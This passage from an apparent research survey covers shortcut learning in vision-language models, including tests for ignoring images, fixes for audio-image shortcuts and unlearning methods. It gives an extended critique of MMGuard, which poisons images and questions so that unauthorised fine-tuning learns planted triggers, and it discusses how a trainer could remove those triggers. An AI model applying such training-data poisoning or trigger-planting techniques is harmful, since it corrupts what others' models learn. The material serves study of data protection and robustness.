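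An earlier benchmark, MM-SpuBench, tests models more directly by showing them an object and offering four features, only one of which really identifies it. Yang, Lee and colleagues point out that a model may choose a spurious feature on this test and still use the right one when it recognises the object. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports scores of 59.7 percent for LLaVA-1.6-7B, 73.8 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and 60.1 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. These scores measure how well the models can identify the features that matter, and are weaker evidence of which features they use.

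### High scores without images

A model can also ignore the picture and rely on the question alone, as in the example of the yellow banana. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 questions about pictures without supplying the pictures, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing pictures more than 60 percent of the time on average. The paper calls such a description a *mirage*. In medical cases, the models described disease far more often than health.

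They then removed the images from six standard benchmarks. Four models kept an average of 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy. That figure includes lucky guesses, so it overstates how much the models could answer without the images. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 75 percent with the image and 50 percent by guessing without it would keep two thirds of its accuracy.

But guessing doesn't explain everything. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 44 percent without the images and 61.5 percent with them. Asadi and colleagues write that in every case, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. But their own counts appear to include exceptions, such as Gemini 3 Pro, which answered 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly without images, or 32 percent, and gained another 37 points with them.

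The wording and structure of a benchmark's questions can reveal the answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The training set had over 570,000 questions in the same style, so the model had many examples from which to learn how right and wrong options were written. The result is strong evidence that doing well on the benchmark doesn't require the images, but it doesn't show that the multimodal models ignored the images they were given.

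To make a fairer test, Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left only 23 to 26 percent of the questions on three benchmarks. But the method also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. With five options, three models guessing independently would eliminate 49 percent of the questions even if every question required the image. The remaining questions are also ones on which the models' first guess is wrong. GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4 percent on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues say that these scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

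GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the question as if the image were there. Benchmark designers who ask a model to guess in this way to find questions that don't need the image will therefore miss some.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that when the questions already predict most of the answers, training on more data of the same kind won't make a model use the image. Training also never includes questions with missing images, so the model doesn't learn to notice when an image is missing. Across ten domains, images raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 points, depending on the domain.

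Benchmarks can be built to avoid most of these textual clues. On the open-ended questions of *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of CT and MRI scans, models that were not shown the images scored only 2 to 10 percent. Many of their correct answers came from saying there was no disease, which is right for a healthy patient.

### Does the model ignore the image?

To test whether a model uses the image, it is better to swap in a different image and keep the question the same than to remove the image, because a model that normally uses the image may guess when it has none. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*.

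For questions about whether a patient had a certain finding, such as fluid around the lungs, the researchers replaced the X-ray with one from another patient. In one test the new X-ray had the same correct answer, and in the other it had the opposite answer. A model that reads X-rays well should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second. A model that ignores the image will never change its answer, and one that reacts to irrelevant details will change it about equally often in both cases.

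The table shows how often each system changed an answer that had originally been correct:

| System | Accuracy | Changed, same correct answer | Changed, opposite correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
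| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier, image only | 72.2% | 17.7% | 59.5% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything, so it ignored the image. Mistral's answers changed, but the changes did not follow the correct answer. The other three multimodal models used the image, but they kept about half of their originally correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong.

The last row suggests a cause for that half other than the text. The image-only classifier (whose accuracy covers only the questions about findings) received no question text, and it still failed to change about 40 percent of its answers. A system can fail this test because it reads X-rays poorly, even if it isn't guessing from the question.

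A separate problem with the benchmark is that a text-only model can outscore one that uses the image when the answers are badly balanced. In one block of 452 questions, every patient had the finding in question, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 100 percent. The text-only model scored 91.8 percent there, more than Gemma-4. On questions that did require the image, Lotfinia and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which gives 50 percent to any constant answer. Gemma-4 scored 63.4 percent on those questions and the text-only model 53.0 percent.

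A model's behaviour without a proper image did not reliably show whether it used the X-ray when it had one. When the researchers replaced the X-ray with a photograph of a cat, Gemma-4 replied 1,562 times that it couldn't answer because there was no chest. With no image at all, Gemma-4 declined every question about a finding, while Qwen3-VL still gave answers, yet both were among the models that used the X-ray when they had one.

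*SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) tests models that write X-ray reports by covering parts of the image, and distinguishes two failures. In a *direct shortcut*, the model still reports a disease after the researchers cover the area that shows it. In a *contextual shortcut*, the model stops reporting a visible disease when they cover a different disease that often accompanies it. Of the eight models tested, the ones that wrote the best reports did not always rely most on the right areas. Contextual shortcuts may be partly reasonable, since doctors also use one sign to interpret another, but a model should still report a disease that is clearly visible.

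### Sound and image

A model can also learn a shortcut in which it uses one input to answer a question about another. Some models accept sound as well as images, and in most videos the two agree, so a model asked whether a cello is playing can usually answer from the images. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, measured this shortcut by taking two clips with different answers to the same question and combining their images and sounds in all four ways.

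For each combination, they computed a margin $m$, the log-probability of the first clip's answer minus that of the second clip's answer. If $m_{12}$ is the margin with the image from clip 1 and the sound from clip 2, the effects of sound and image are

$$E_{\text{sound}}=\tfrac12\big[(m_{11}-m_{12})+(m_{21}-m_{22})\big],\qquad E_{\text{image}}=\tfrac12\big[(m_{11}-m_{21})+(m_{12}-m_{22})\big]$$

The *Shortcut Index* is the image's share of the total:

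$$\text{SI}=\frac{|E_{\text{image}}|}{|E_{\text{sound}}|+|E_{\text{image}}|}$$

Suppose the margins $m_{11}$, $m_{12}$, $m_{21}$ and $m_{22}$ are 3, 1, −1 and −3. Changing the sound shifts the margin by 2 and changing the image shifts it by 4, so the index is 0.67. The question is about sound, so the ideal index is zero, but the model's preferred answer follows the image in all four cases.

In two families of models, Ma and Lin found an index of about one half. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, did not fix the problem. A reward for the right answer is the same whether the model used the audio or the image, and adding rewards from a judge model based on the model's descriptions made the image's effect larger. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* reports something similar for medical questions. Of the models compared, the one trained by reinforcement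 learning with images had the highest accuracy, 58.8 percent, but the lowest sensitivity to changes in the image.

### Training on swapped samples

Ma and Lin's fix is to train the model on the same four combinations. When a question is about the sound, the correct answer is the one for the clip the sound came from. Each answer then appears once with each image, so the image no longer helps predict it. When a question is about the image, the correct answer is the one for the clip the image came from, which keeps the model from learning to ignore images.

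They trained on 6,176 combinations and tested on 128 held-out groups of sound questions. The index fell 59.9 percent, from 0.559 to 0.224. When sound and image disagreed, the model's written answers followed the sound 13.7 percentage points more often. In separate tests during development, the image's effect fell from 1.05 to nearly zero, so the improvement did not come only from a stronger response to sound.

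Several controls indicate that the model needed examples where the two inputs disagreed and the label followed the correct input. Hiding one input at random during training left the index about twice as high as the full method did, probably because a missing image doesn't contradict the sound. Training the model to report mismatched clips was no better. Training on only the original, unswapped clips reduced the index about a third as much as the full method and did not make written answers follow the sound more often.

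The repair also worked on AVQA, a dataset of everyday sounds that the researchers had not used for training. The image's effect fell by 62 percent, and answers followed the sound 18 points more often. This suggests that the model had learned which input to use rather than new facts about particular instruments. But the result covers only one type of conflict, so it doesn't show that the model would also stop relying on backgrounds or on the wording of a question.

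*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) applies a similar idea to medical images. It pairs each image with one that CLIP scores as similar but that has a different label, and trains the model to give different answers for the two. Similar images should be more useful than blank ones here, because the model has to find the detail that changes the diagnosis.

### Do repairs carry over to new cues?

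None of the five kinds of prompt that Hosseini and colleagues tried removed the gap, even one that warned the model about the most misleading cue for each object. Telling LLaVA to concentrate on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds raised its rate of false reports on pictures with the cue from 12.5 to 24.6 percent.

Yang, Lee and colleagues had more success with a prompt that asked the model to list possible misleading features before it answered. On the original SpuriVerse questions, the prompt raised accuracy from 38 to 52 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 16 to 42 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's gain probably overstates the benefit, because it had got these questions wrong under the old prompt, so almost any change in its answers could raise its score.

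They also fine-tuned two models on some of the cues and tested them on others, which is the most direct test of whether a repair carries over. The table gives accuracy on original questions with unseen cues and on ordinary questions:

| Fine-tuned on | Unseen cues, Llama-3.2-11B | Unseen cues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary questions, Llama | Ordinary questions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
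| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Original questions with cues | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Artificial pictures with cues | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Artificial pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

The gains on unseen cues are large, though each test used only about 25 original questions. Yang, Lee and colleagues conclude that the models learned to avoid shortcuts in general. They think the models did worse on ordinary questions because much of their normal performance had depended on shortcuts.

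Both results could also arise if the models learned to reject whatever answer the most obvious feature suggests, since that answer was wrong in every training example with a cue. This new shortcut would work well on new SpuriVerse questions but badly on ordinary ones, where an umbrella often does mean rain. Safety fine-tuning can have a similar side effect, tying a model's refusals to the wording of a request instead of its content. Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered some of the lost accuracy. A test with equal numbers of helpful and misleading cues would show more clearly what the models had learned.

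Yang, Nushi and colleagues retrained only CLIP's final projections, with extra losses that separate each class from its spurious cue. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 23 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning with a ResNet-50 encoder and 32 points higher with a transformer. They report no loss in average accuracy. The later comparison in the unlearning paper found a similar worst-group score but an average of 84.7 percent, compared with 93.5 percent for ordinary fine-tuning, so any loss in average accuracy may depend on how one trains the model. The method also requires the cue to be identified in advance, so it isn't designed to protect against others.

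Partition-aware unlearning tries to remove a link that the model has already learned. Its most effective version, PURGE-M, finds likely cues much as SpurLens does and sorts pictures by whether they contain the object and the cue. Pictures of the object without the cue form the set to *retain*. Pictures of the cue without the object form the set to *forget*. Training then raises the probability of "yes" on the first set and lowers it on the second:

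$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\ln p(\text{yes})+\frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\ln\!\left[1+\left(\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p_0(\text{yes})}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability the original model gave, $\lambda$ sets the strength of forgetting, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the penalty depends on the ratio. Once "yes" is much less likely than it was at the start, the second term has almost no gradient. This makes the method less likely to damage the model than pushing the probability down without limit.

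On a held-out part of the same constructed dataset, worst-group accuracy rose from 32.0 to 60.1 percent for LLaVA-1.6-7B, from 46.3 to 62.8 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 47.5 to 59.2 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. In pictures with a cue but no object, LLaVA falsely reported the object 19.8 percent of the time, down from 56 percent. Of 2,400 MM-SpuBench questions, LLaVA's answers changed from wrong to right on 464 and from right to wrong on 18.

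The evidence that this carries over to new cues is weaker than for SpuriVerse, because the researchers did not hold out whole types of cue. On MM-SpuBench, which at least uses different questions, LLaVA's score rose from 59.7 percent to either 71.9 or 78.3 percent (the paper gives both figures). Qwen3-VL's score rose from 73.8 to 88.7 percent, but Qwen3.5's rose only from 60.1 to 64.3 percent.

The method leaves the image encoder unchanged, so any bias that Hosseini and colleagues detected there would remain. For LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, the researchers also trained the projector, which worked better than training the language model alone. They could not do this for Qwen3.5, whose image and language parts are more tightly joined, and this may be one reason it improved less.

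## 2026: Perturbations that redirect attention during fine-tuning

Unlearning methods weaken bad links that a model learned by accident. People who want to keep others from training on their pictures want to do the opposite, and plant a link so easy to learn that the model learns it instead of the content. Zhao and colleagues published one such method, MMGuard, in May 2026 and revised it in November. It is for creators, news outlets and curators of medical images who publish pictures with text and expect someone to fine-tune a released vision-language model on them without permission.

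One MMGuard example is a street photograph with the question "Is there a dedicated bicycle lane?" and the answer "yes". Before publishing this sample, the owner adds faint noise to the photograph and a short trigger to the question, but leaves the answer unchanged. As with earlier unlearnable examples, a model can then fit the sample without getting better at finding bicycle lanes. MMGuard also tries to control where the model attends while it learns.

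The owner doesn't know which model someone will fine-tune, so MMGuard uses one or more stand-in models. It briefly fine-tunes a stand-in on the altered samples, adjusts the noise and the trigger to suit the resulting model, and repeats. When Zhao and colleagues skipped this fine-tuning, the protection was much weaker.

### What half-protected data still teach

If only the photograph carries noise, a model can still learn from the question and answer how people ask about streets, what form the answer should take and how often it is "yes". If only the question carries a trigger, the model can still learn to connect the lane in the photograph with the answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that protecting only one side may even help the person training the model, because it can act as *regularisation*, a disturbance during training that discourages memorisation and improves results on new data.

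Altering both the image and the text doesn't remove the content either. The lane is still visible under the noise, and the question is still about it. The planted features only compete with the real ones, some of which a pretrained model has already learned. Liu and colleagues had already observed this in 2024, when a pretrained transformer version of CLIP learned the names of protected faces almost as well as those of unprotected ones.

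Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, studied the problem in image classifiers. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on protected versions of CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives accuracy on clean test pictures, where guessing would score 10 percent:

| Pretrained network | Clean training data | Error-minimising noise | Noise made to resist adversarial training | BAIT |
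|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.1% | 61.8% | 74.5% | 14.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 57.5% | 85.1% | 14.8% |
| VGG-11 | 88.4% | 80.9% | 63.3% | 22.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 87.2% | 63.3% | 61.1% | 20.3% |

Error-minimising noise, the original method, had pushed the accuracy of a classifier trained from scratch below 20 percent. But it gave a pretrained ResNet-18 almost no protection on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Accuracy was 55.5 percent with the noise, compared with 55.7 percent on clean data.

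To check that pretraining was the cause, Li and colleagues replaced the layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 with randomly initialized ones, a few at a time. The fewer pretrained layers remained, the better the protection worked. They also measured how much training changed the network's parameters. Training on protected data barely changed the parameters of a randomly initialized network, as expected if the noise quickly lowers the loss. It changed those of a pretrained network about as much as training on clean data did, and the network's accuracy on clean test pictures rose along with its training accuracy. A pretrained network already has features for cats and trucks, so training can connect those features to the labels before the network learns to detect the noise.

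The last column of the table is their remedy, BAIT, which gives each class its own noise pattern. If someone adds the "truck" pattern to a picture of a cat, a model trained on the protected data should answer "truck". In symbols, BAIT chooses the noise $\delta$ to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x^{i}+\delta^{j}),\,y^{j}\big)\qquad (i\neq j)$$

where $x^i$ is a picture from class $i$, $\delta^j$ is the noise for class $j$ and $y^j$ is that class's label. The model $f_\theta$ has itself been training on pictures with the right noise and the right labels. Ordinary error-minimising noise only has to agree with the content, while this noise has to overpower it, which a pretrained model's existing features make harder. BAIT depends on a fixed list of classes, however, and the answers in visual question answering have no such list. *Multimodal* data therefore need another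 way to make the noise win.

*TextCloak* (2026) extends unlearnable examples to text-only data used to fine-tune language models to follow instructions and reason.

### Two ways to steer attention

MMGuard tries to change which tokens the answer draws on. Zhao and colleagues describe this with the *attention mass*. At each layer $k$, every attention head gives each answer token a set of weights over the other tokens. Averaging these weights over the heads $H$ and the answer tokens $S$ gives one share for each token $b$:

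$$\bar A_k(b)=\frac{1}{|H|\,|S|}\sum_{h\in H}\sum_{a\in S}A^{(k,h)}_{a,b}$$

The shares add up to one. Suppose a layer has two heads and the answer is a single token. One head puts 0.6 of its weight on the bicycle lane and 0.1 on the trigger, and the other puts 0.2 on the lane and 0.5 on the trigger. Averaging over the heads gives the lane an attention mass of 0.4 and the trigger 0.3.

The *binding loss* compares these shares with a target set of tokens $R$. If $U_R$ is the distribution that spreads all attention evenly over $R$, the loss is the average over the chosen layers $K$ of a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

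$$\ell_{\text{mass}}(S,R)=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}D_{\text{KL}}\big(U_R\,\|\,\bar A_k\big)$$

When the tokens in $R$ have equal shares that sum to $m$, the divergence is $-\ln m$. It is 2.30 for a trigger with a total share of 0.1 and 0.11 for one with a total share of 0.9.

The first of MMGuard's two objectives, *Bridge Path Hijack* (BPH), is the sum of three such losses. The first draws the answer's attention to the trigger. The second draws it to the *perturbed image tokens*, which are the tokens for the patches with the strongest average noise. The third draws the trigger's attention to these image tokens, so that the planted features on the two sides support each other.

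BPH prescribes a route, which may not suit a model that combines images and text differently from the stand-in. The alternative, *Contrastive Routing Shift* (CRS), only requires the answer's attention on the protected sample to differ from its attention on the clean one:

$$\ell_{\text{CRS}}=-\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\bar A_k^{\text{clean}}\,\|\,\bar A_k^{\text{protected}}\big)$$

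Because of the minus sign, lowering this loss increases the divergence. Suppose the lane gets 0.6 of the attention in the clean photograph and 0.1 in the protected one, and other tokens get the rest. The divergence is $0.6\ln 6+0.4\ln(0.4/0.9)=0.75$. Each term is weighted by its share of attention in the clean photograph, so the loss falls most when attention leaves the tokens the model would normally use.

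MMGuard adds either objective to the usual loss for predicting the answer. Each also has a "Max" version, which keeps the attention objective but reverses the prediction loss, so the noise and trigger make the answer harder to learn. This version disrupts training directly, without depending on a shortcut.

### What the theorem guarantees

Zhao and colleagues prove that if the binding loss is low, attention changes greatly when the planted features disappear. They measure the change with the *total variation distance* (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tokens. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

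Suppose the binding loss between the answer and the trigger is $\eta=0.08$. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two distributions is at most the square root of half their divergence. The answer's attention is therefore, averaged over the layers, within $\sqrt{0.08/2}=0.2$ of a distribution that lies entirely on the trigger, so at least 0.8 of the attention must lie on the trigger. A clean question has no trigger, and its share there is zero. The two attention patterns then differ by at least 0.8. In general,

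$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\text{TV}\big(\bar A_k^{\text{protected}},\bar A_k^{\text{clean}}\big)\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{\eta/2}$$

The bound could be tighter. The divergence from an even spread over $R$ is at least $-\ln m$, so a binding loss of 0.08 implies a share of at least $e^{-0.08}=0.92$. The published bound also falls to zero when the loss reaches 2, so it is uninformative from that point on.

A larger problem is that the theorem is about attention, and a model can shift its attention and still answer correctly. If 80 percent of the attention lies on words that are missing from the next question, that 80 percent must move elsewhere, because the weights always sum to one. The proof doesn't rule out its returning to the bicycle lane, and a pretrained model that could find the lane before fine-tuning may well still be able to.

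Attention heads are also redundant, so information that loses one route to the answer can probably take another. Kim and colleagues found that this redundancy grows with model size.

The theorem also assumes that the fine-tuned model has a low binding loss, but nobody trains that model to have one. The owner changes the data to lower the binding loss on a stand-in model, and the person who later fine-tunes a model lowers only the loss on the answers. Experiments are needed to show whether attention in the second model follows the planted route. Zhao and colleagues show one sample, the bicycle lane, in which attention moves as intended from the road to patches of sky and a streetlight where the noise is strong.

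The two parts of BPH that concern the answer also conflict, because both depend on the same limited attention. If the trigger gets 92 percent of it, the perturbed image tokens get at most 8 percent, and their binding loss is at least 2.5. If both parts count equally, their sum is lowest when the trigger and the perturbed image tokens each get half of the attention. Each loss is then 0.69, and the theorem guarantees a shift of only 0.41.

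The guarantee is even weaker for the perturbed image tokens. The proof treats them as absent from the clean image because patches can't be ranked by noise when there is none. That argument works for the trigger, which is absent from the clean image, but the patches remain. The model can still attend to the sky in the clean photograph, for example, and if it does, its attention may shift very little.

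The objective's definition of the answer's attention has a subtler gap. A generative model predicts each token from the position before it, so the answer "yes" comes from the last token of the prompt, and the attention of the "yes" token affects only what follows. Taken literally, then, the binding loss for a one-word answer leaves out the attention that produces the answer. Noise that draws the attention of the "yes" token probably also draws that of the last prompt token, since both compare their queries with the same image tokens, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

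### Results with the same model

Most of the evidence comes from the experiments rather than the proof. Zhao and colleagues used six public sets of questions about images. TextVQA asks about writing in photographs, DocVQA about scanned documents, VQA-RAD about medical scans, and RealWorldQA about everyday scenes such as streets. ScienceQA has school science questions, and MMStar has reasoning questions chosen because they require the image. After fine-tuning on protected data, they always tested on clean questions.

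The protection was strongest when the fine-tuned model was the stand-in itself, Qwen3-VL-4B. On TextVQA, this model scored about 87 percent after clean fine-tuning, about 78 with BPH, 73 with CRS, and roughly 60 with the Max versions. The Max versions also lowered scores by up to about 17 points on MMStar and 15 on DocVQA. The model often did no better than without fine-tuning, or worse. On ScienceQA and VQA-RAD, the reductions were only 3 to 5 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute these smaller reductions to the language prior, since a model that can guess many answers from the question loses less when its use of the image is disrupted.

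With BPH and CRS, training loss ended one to two orders of magnitude below the loss on clean data, as the shortcut account predicts. On MMStar, it fell below 0.001, while clean fine-tuning settled near 0.01. A loss of 0.001 on a token means the model gives that token a probability of 99.9 percent, compared with 99 percent at a loss of 0.01, so the gradient is about a tenth as large. The model fitted the protected samples almost perfectly but did worse on new ones.

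With the Max versions, the loss levelled off at a high value however long training continued. On DocVQA it stayed between 1 and 10, compared with 0.14 for clean data. An opponent who monitors the loss could notice this and discard the samples, which makes the Max versions a worse choice when the opponent is careful.

The effect shrank as the fine-tuned model became less like the stand-in. The reductions on TextVQA, DocVQA and MMStar were 4 to 10 points for the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, and 0 to 5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is from the previous generation.

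### Results with an unknown model

An owner will seldom know which model to protect against, so the most realistic test used stand-ins from outside the families of the fine-tuned models. Zhao and colleagues built the protection with Qwen3-VL-4B and MiniCPM-V-4 and then fine-tuned five other models. The results on TextVQA were:

| Model | No fine-tuning | Clean data | Noise and trigger, uncoupled | BPH | Gain kept with BPH |
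|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 14.5% | 82.0% | 79.5% | 76.0% | 91% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 0.0% | 85.0% | 82.5% | 82.0% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.5% | 83.0% | 80.0% | 75.5% | 74% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.5% | 55.5% | 52.0% | 51.0% | none |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.0% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% | none |

"Uncoupled" means the samples carried both noise and a trigger, but the researchers hadn't used an attention objective to tie the two together. Llama gained 67.5 points from clean data and 61.5 from protected data, so it kept about 91 percent of the benefit. BPH removed the whole benefit only for the two models that had gained 4 points or less.

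The 91 percent may overstate how much *visual* skill survived. TextVQA counts an answer only if it matches a reference after simple clean-up, so a model that replies in a full sentence scores zero even when it has read the text in the image correctly. GLM's score of zero before fine-tuning almost certainly reflects the form of its answers, and some of Llama's low score may too. Protected data still teach the right form because MMGuard leaves the answers unchanged, and this benefits the person training the model.

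Five models and six datasets make 30 combinations. Averaged over all of them, the reductions relative to clean fine-tuning were:

| Protection | Average reduction |
|---|---|
| Image noise only | 2.4 points |
| Text trigger only | 2.5 points |
| Both, uncoupled | 2.8 points |
| BPH | 5.0 points |
| CRS | 4.9 points |

Clean fine-tuning had raised scores by 24 points on average, so BPH removed about a fifth of that gain. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the model still did better after training on protected data than with no fine-tuning. A company that cares only about results would therefore usually still want the data.

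The attention objective seems to contribute to the effect, since adding a trigger to the noise hardly helped until the two were coupled, which nearly doubled the effect. Each individual difference represents a small number of questions, because the test sets had only 153 to 451. TextVQA scores move in half-point steps, which implies 200 questions, so Llama's drop from 79.5 to 76.0 percent amounts to seven questions. The consistency of the results is better evidence than any single score, as BPH gave a lower score than the uncoupled version in 29 of the 30 combinations, all except InternVL on DocVQA.

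Some scores rose instead of falling. Image noise alone, for example, raised Llama's score on RealWorldQA from 56.6 to 61.4 percent. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to regularisation rather than statistical noise. But with 153 questions, the difference is about seven answers, and each score has a standard error of about 4 points from chance alone. The researchers also describe the uncoupled version's reductions of 1 to 5 points as within random variation, though many of MMGuard's own reductions are of that size. Regularisation is a reasonable guess, but establishing it would require repeated fine-tuning runs.

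No other group appears to have replicated these experiments yet. The closest independent evidence is Li and colleagues' study of pretrained classifiers, which gives a reason to expect these results. The five models could already read signs and documents to some degree, so they had useful features to build on from the start of fine-tuning.

### Which parts matter

To see what each component contributes, Zhao and colleagues removed them one at a time. The table gives approximate accuracy averaged over the six datasets, so a lower figure means stronger protection:

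| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full BPH | 66% |
| Without the trigger | 69% |
| Noise and trigger, without the attention objective | 70% |
| Image noise alone | 71% |
| Without the image noise | 72% |
| Text trigger alone | 73% |

The attention objective contributes about 4 points when both planted features are present but only 1 or 2 when there is just one, so it works mainly by combining them. Removing either of its two losses that concern the answer reduced its contribution by about 2 points, and removing the link from trigger to noise reduced it by about 1.

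Removing the noise weakened the protection twice as much as removing the trigger did. The theorem's guarantee is sound for the trigger but doubtful for the perturbed image tokens, even though the noise matters more in practice.

The perturbations reduced accuracy whether fine-tuning updated only a few parameters or all of them. When the researchers trained only the projector, accuracy on TextVQA was about 74 percent with clean data, 65 percent with BPH and 69 percent with CRS. When they updated every parameter, accuracy on TextVQA and DocVQA still fell by 5 to 15 points.

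### Early layers or later ones

MMGuard worked best when the attention objective applied only to the language model's first layer. Average accuracy with BPH was then about 64 percent, compared with 68 percent in the weakest setting, which included more layers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that cross-modal binding emerges early in the language model, whereas most other work places it later.

Fan, Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest opposing evidence in *VisiPruner* (2025). They hid the 10 percent of image tokens that received the most attention and measured accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Hiding these tokens in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B left accuracy unchanged at 62.0 percent. Hiding them in layers 9 to 15 reduced it to 54.1 percent, while hiding the 10 percent that received the least attention in those layers had almost no effect.

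Early attention to the image still served a purpose. When Fan and colleagues hid all image tokens in the first layer, the average score over four benchmarks and two models fell from 72.6 to 65.2. But when they moved all of this attention to one random image token, performance barely changed. They infer that early layers need a token to absorb surplus attention, called an *attention sink*, and that it hardly matters which image token it is.

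Other studies mostly agree. *CLAIM* (2025) reports that attention to the image is strongest in the first two layers, but that heads there carry little usable information. It places the integration of image and text mainly in layers 10 to 17, while *V-SEAM* (2025) places it in layers 6 to 15. Kim and colleagues found that the meaning of the question reaches the last tokens of the prompt before information from the image does.

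Two 2024 papers give some support for an earlier transfer. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found that lower layers pass general features of the whole image into the question tokens. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* traces a transfer through LLaVA's first attention layer, from the last few dozen of its 576 image tokens. However, the paper's evidence for this step is high attention weights, and the experiments in *VisiPruner* show how misleading those can be in early layers.

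MMGuard's result doesn't really contradict others' finding that most of the transfer happens in the middle layers. Zhao and colleagues always started from the first layer and never went past the seventh, so they did not test the objective on the middle layers alone. Including more layers also spreads the objective more thinly, which could weaken it wherever the transfer takes place. And because a change in the first layer affects the input of every later layer, the first layer may be the easiest place from which to disturb the rest, especially if the model depends on a stable attention sink there.

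Their own measurements of the fine-tuned attention support this. The answer's attention to the trigger peaked near layer 15 with BPH, and its attention to the perturbed image tokens peaked near layer 30 with CRS. Although the owner shaped attention in the early layers, the planted route was strongest in the middle and late ones.

### Cleaning, diluting and avoiding the protection

Someone who suspects that a dataset is protected can try to clean it before training. Zhao and colleagues tested nine kinds of preprocessing, including image compression, blurring and removing punctuation. Compression lowered the TextVQA score from about 87 to 77 percent even with clean data, so protected data should be compared with clean data processed the same way. In that comparison, protected data still lowered TextVQA and DocVQA scores by 4 to 10 points after any of the image operations. Cleaning up punctuation,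 capital letters or spaces made almost no difference, because the triggers consist of ordinary words.

Rewriting the question may be the most obvious countermeasure, but none of the nine operations does this. The triggers are easy to notice. *Perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, rose from 39 to about 90 when the researchers inserted them. Three people and three language models rated the text's naturalness on a scale from 1 to 3, and the average fell from 2.9 to 1.6. A scraper could ask a language model to paraphrase every question, which would probably remove most triggers. According to the ablation, BPH without a trigger still provides some protection, but less.

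The alterations also make the images worse for honest readers. On the same scale, the raters' score for how well a person could answer the question fell from 2.7 to 2.3, and their score for how natural the image looked fell from 3.0 to 2.5. Stronger noise improves the protection but becomes visible.

Mixing in clean data weakened the protection gradually. With BPH, accuracy on TextVQA was about 75 percent when few of the samples were protected and about 71 percent when all were. On DocVQA it fell from about 61 to 56 percent. On the other datasets, most of the effect appeared once 20 to 40 percent of the samples were protected. An owner who controls only part of a training set can therefore still have some influence, as a few hundred marked pictures did among millions in the experiments with CLIP. Comparing these models with ones trained on the clean samples alone would show whether the protected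 samples are actively harmful to the trainer, making the mixture do worse, or merely useless, making no difference.

MMGuard cannot protect pictures that are already online, because anyone with an unaltered copy can train on that. It has to optimise the noise and trigger separately for every sample, so the computation required grows with the size of the collection. Zhao and colleagues tested it only against the fine-tuning of existing models. A model pretrained from scratch on mostly protected data would lack the features that helped Llama and GLM, and might be easier to mislead, but few people who scrape a small collection would pretrain a model on it.

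## 2025 to 2026: Whether text or image carries a planted association

MMGuard plants noise in the image and a trigger in the question, and leaving out the noise weakened its protection more than leaving out the trigger. But in most other experiments that plant a mark in both the image and the text, the model learned the text mark and largely ignored the image mark. If the two marks always appear together, either is enough to predict the planted answer, so we can't tell from a low loss which one the model has learned.

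### Testing each half of a joint trigger

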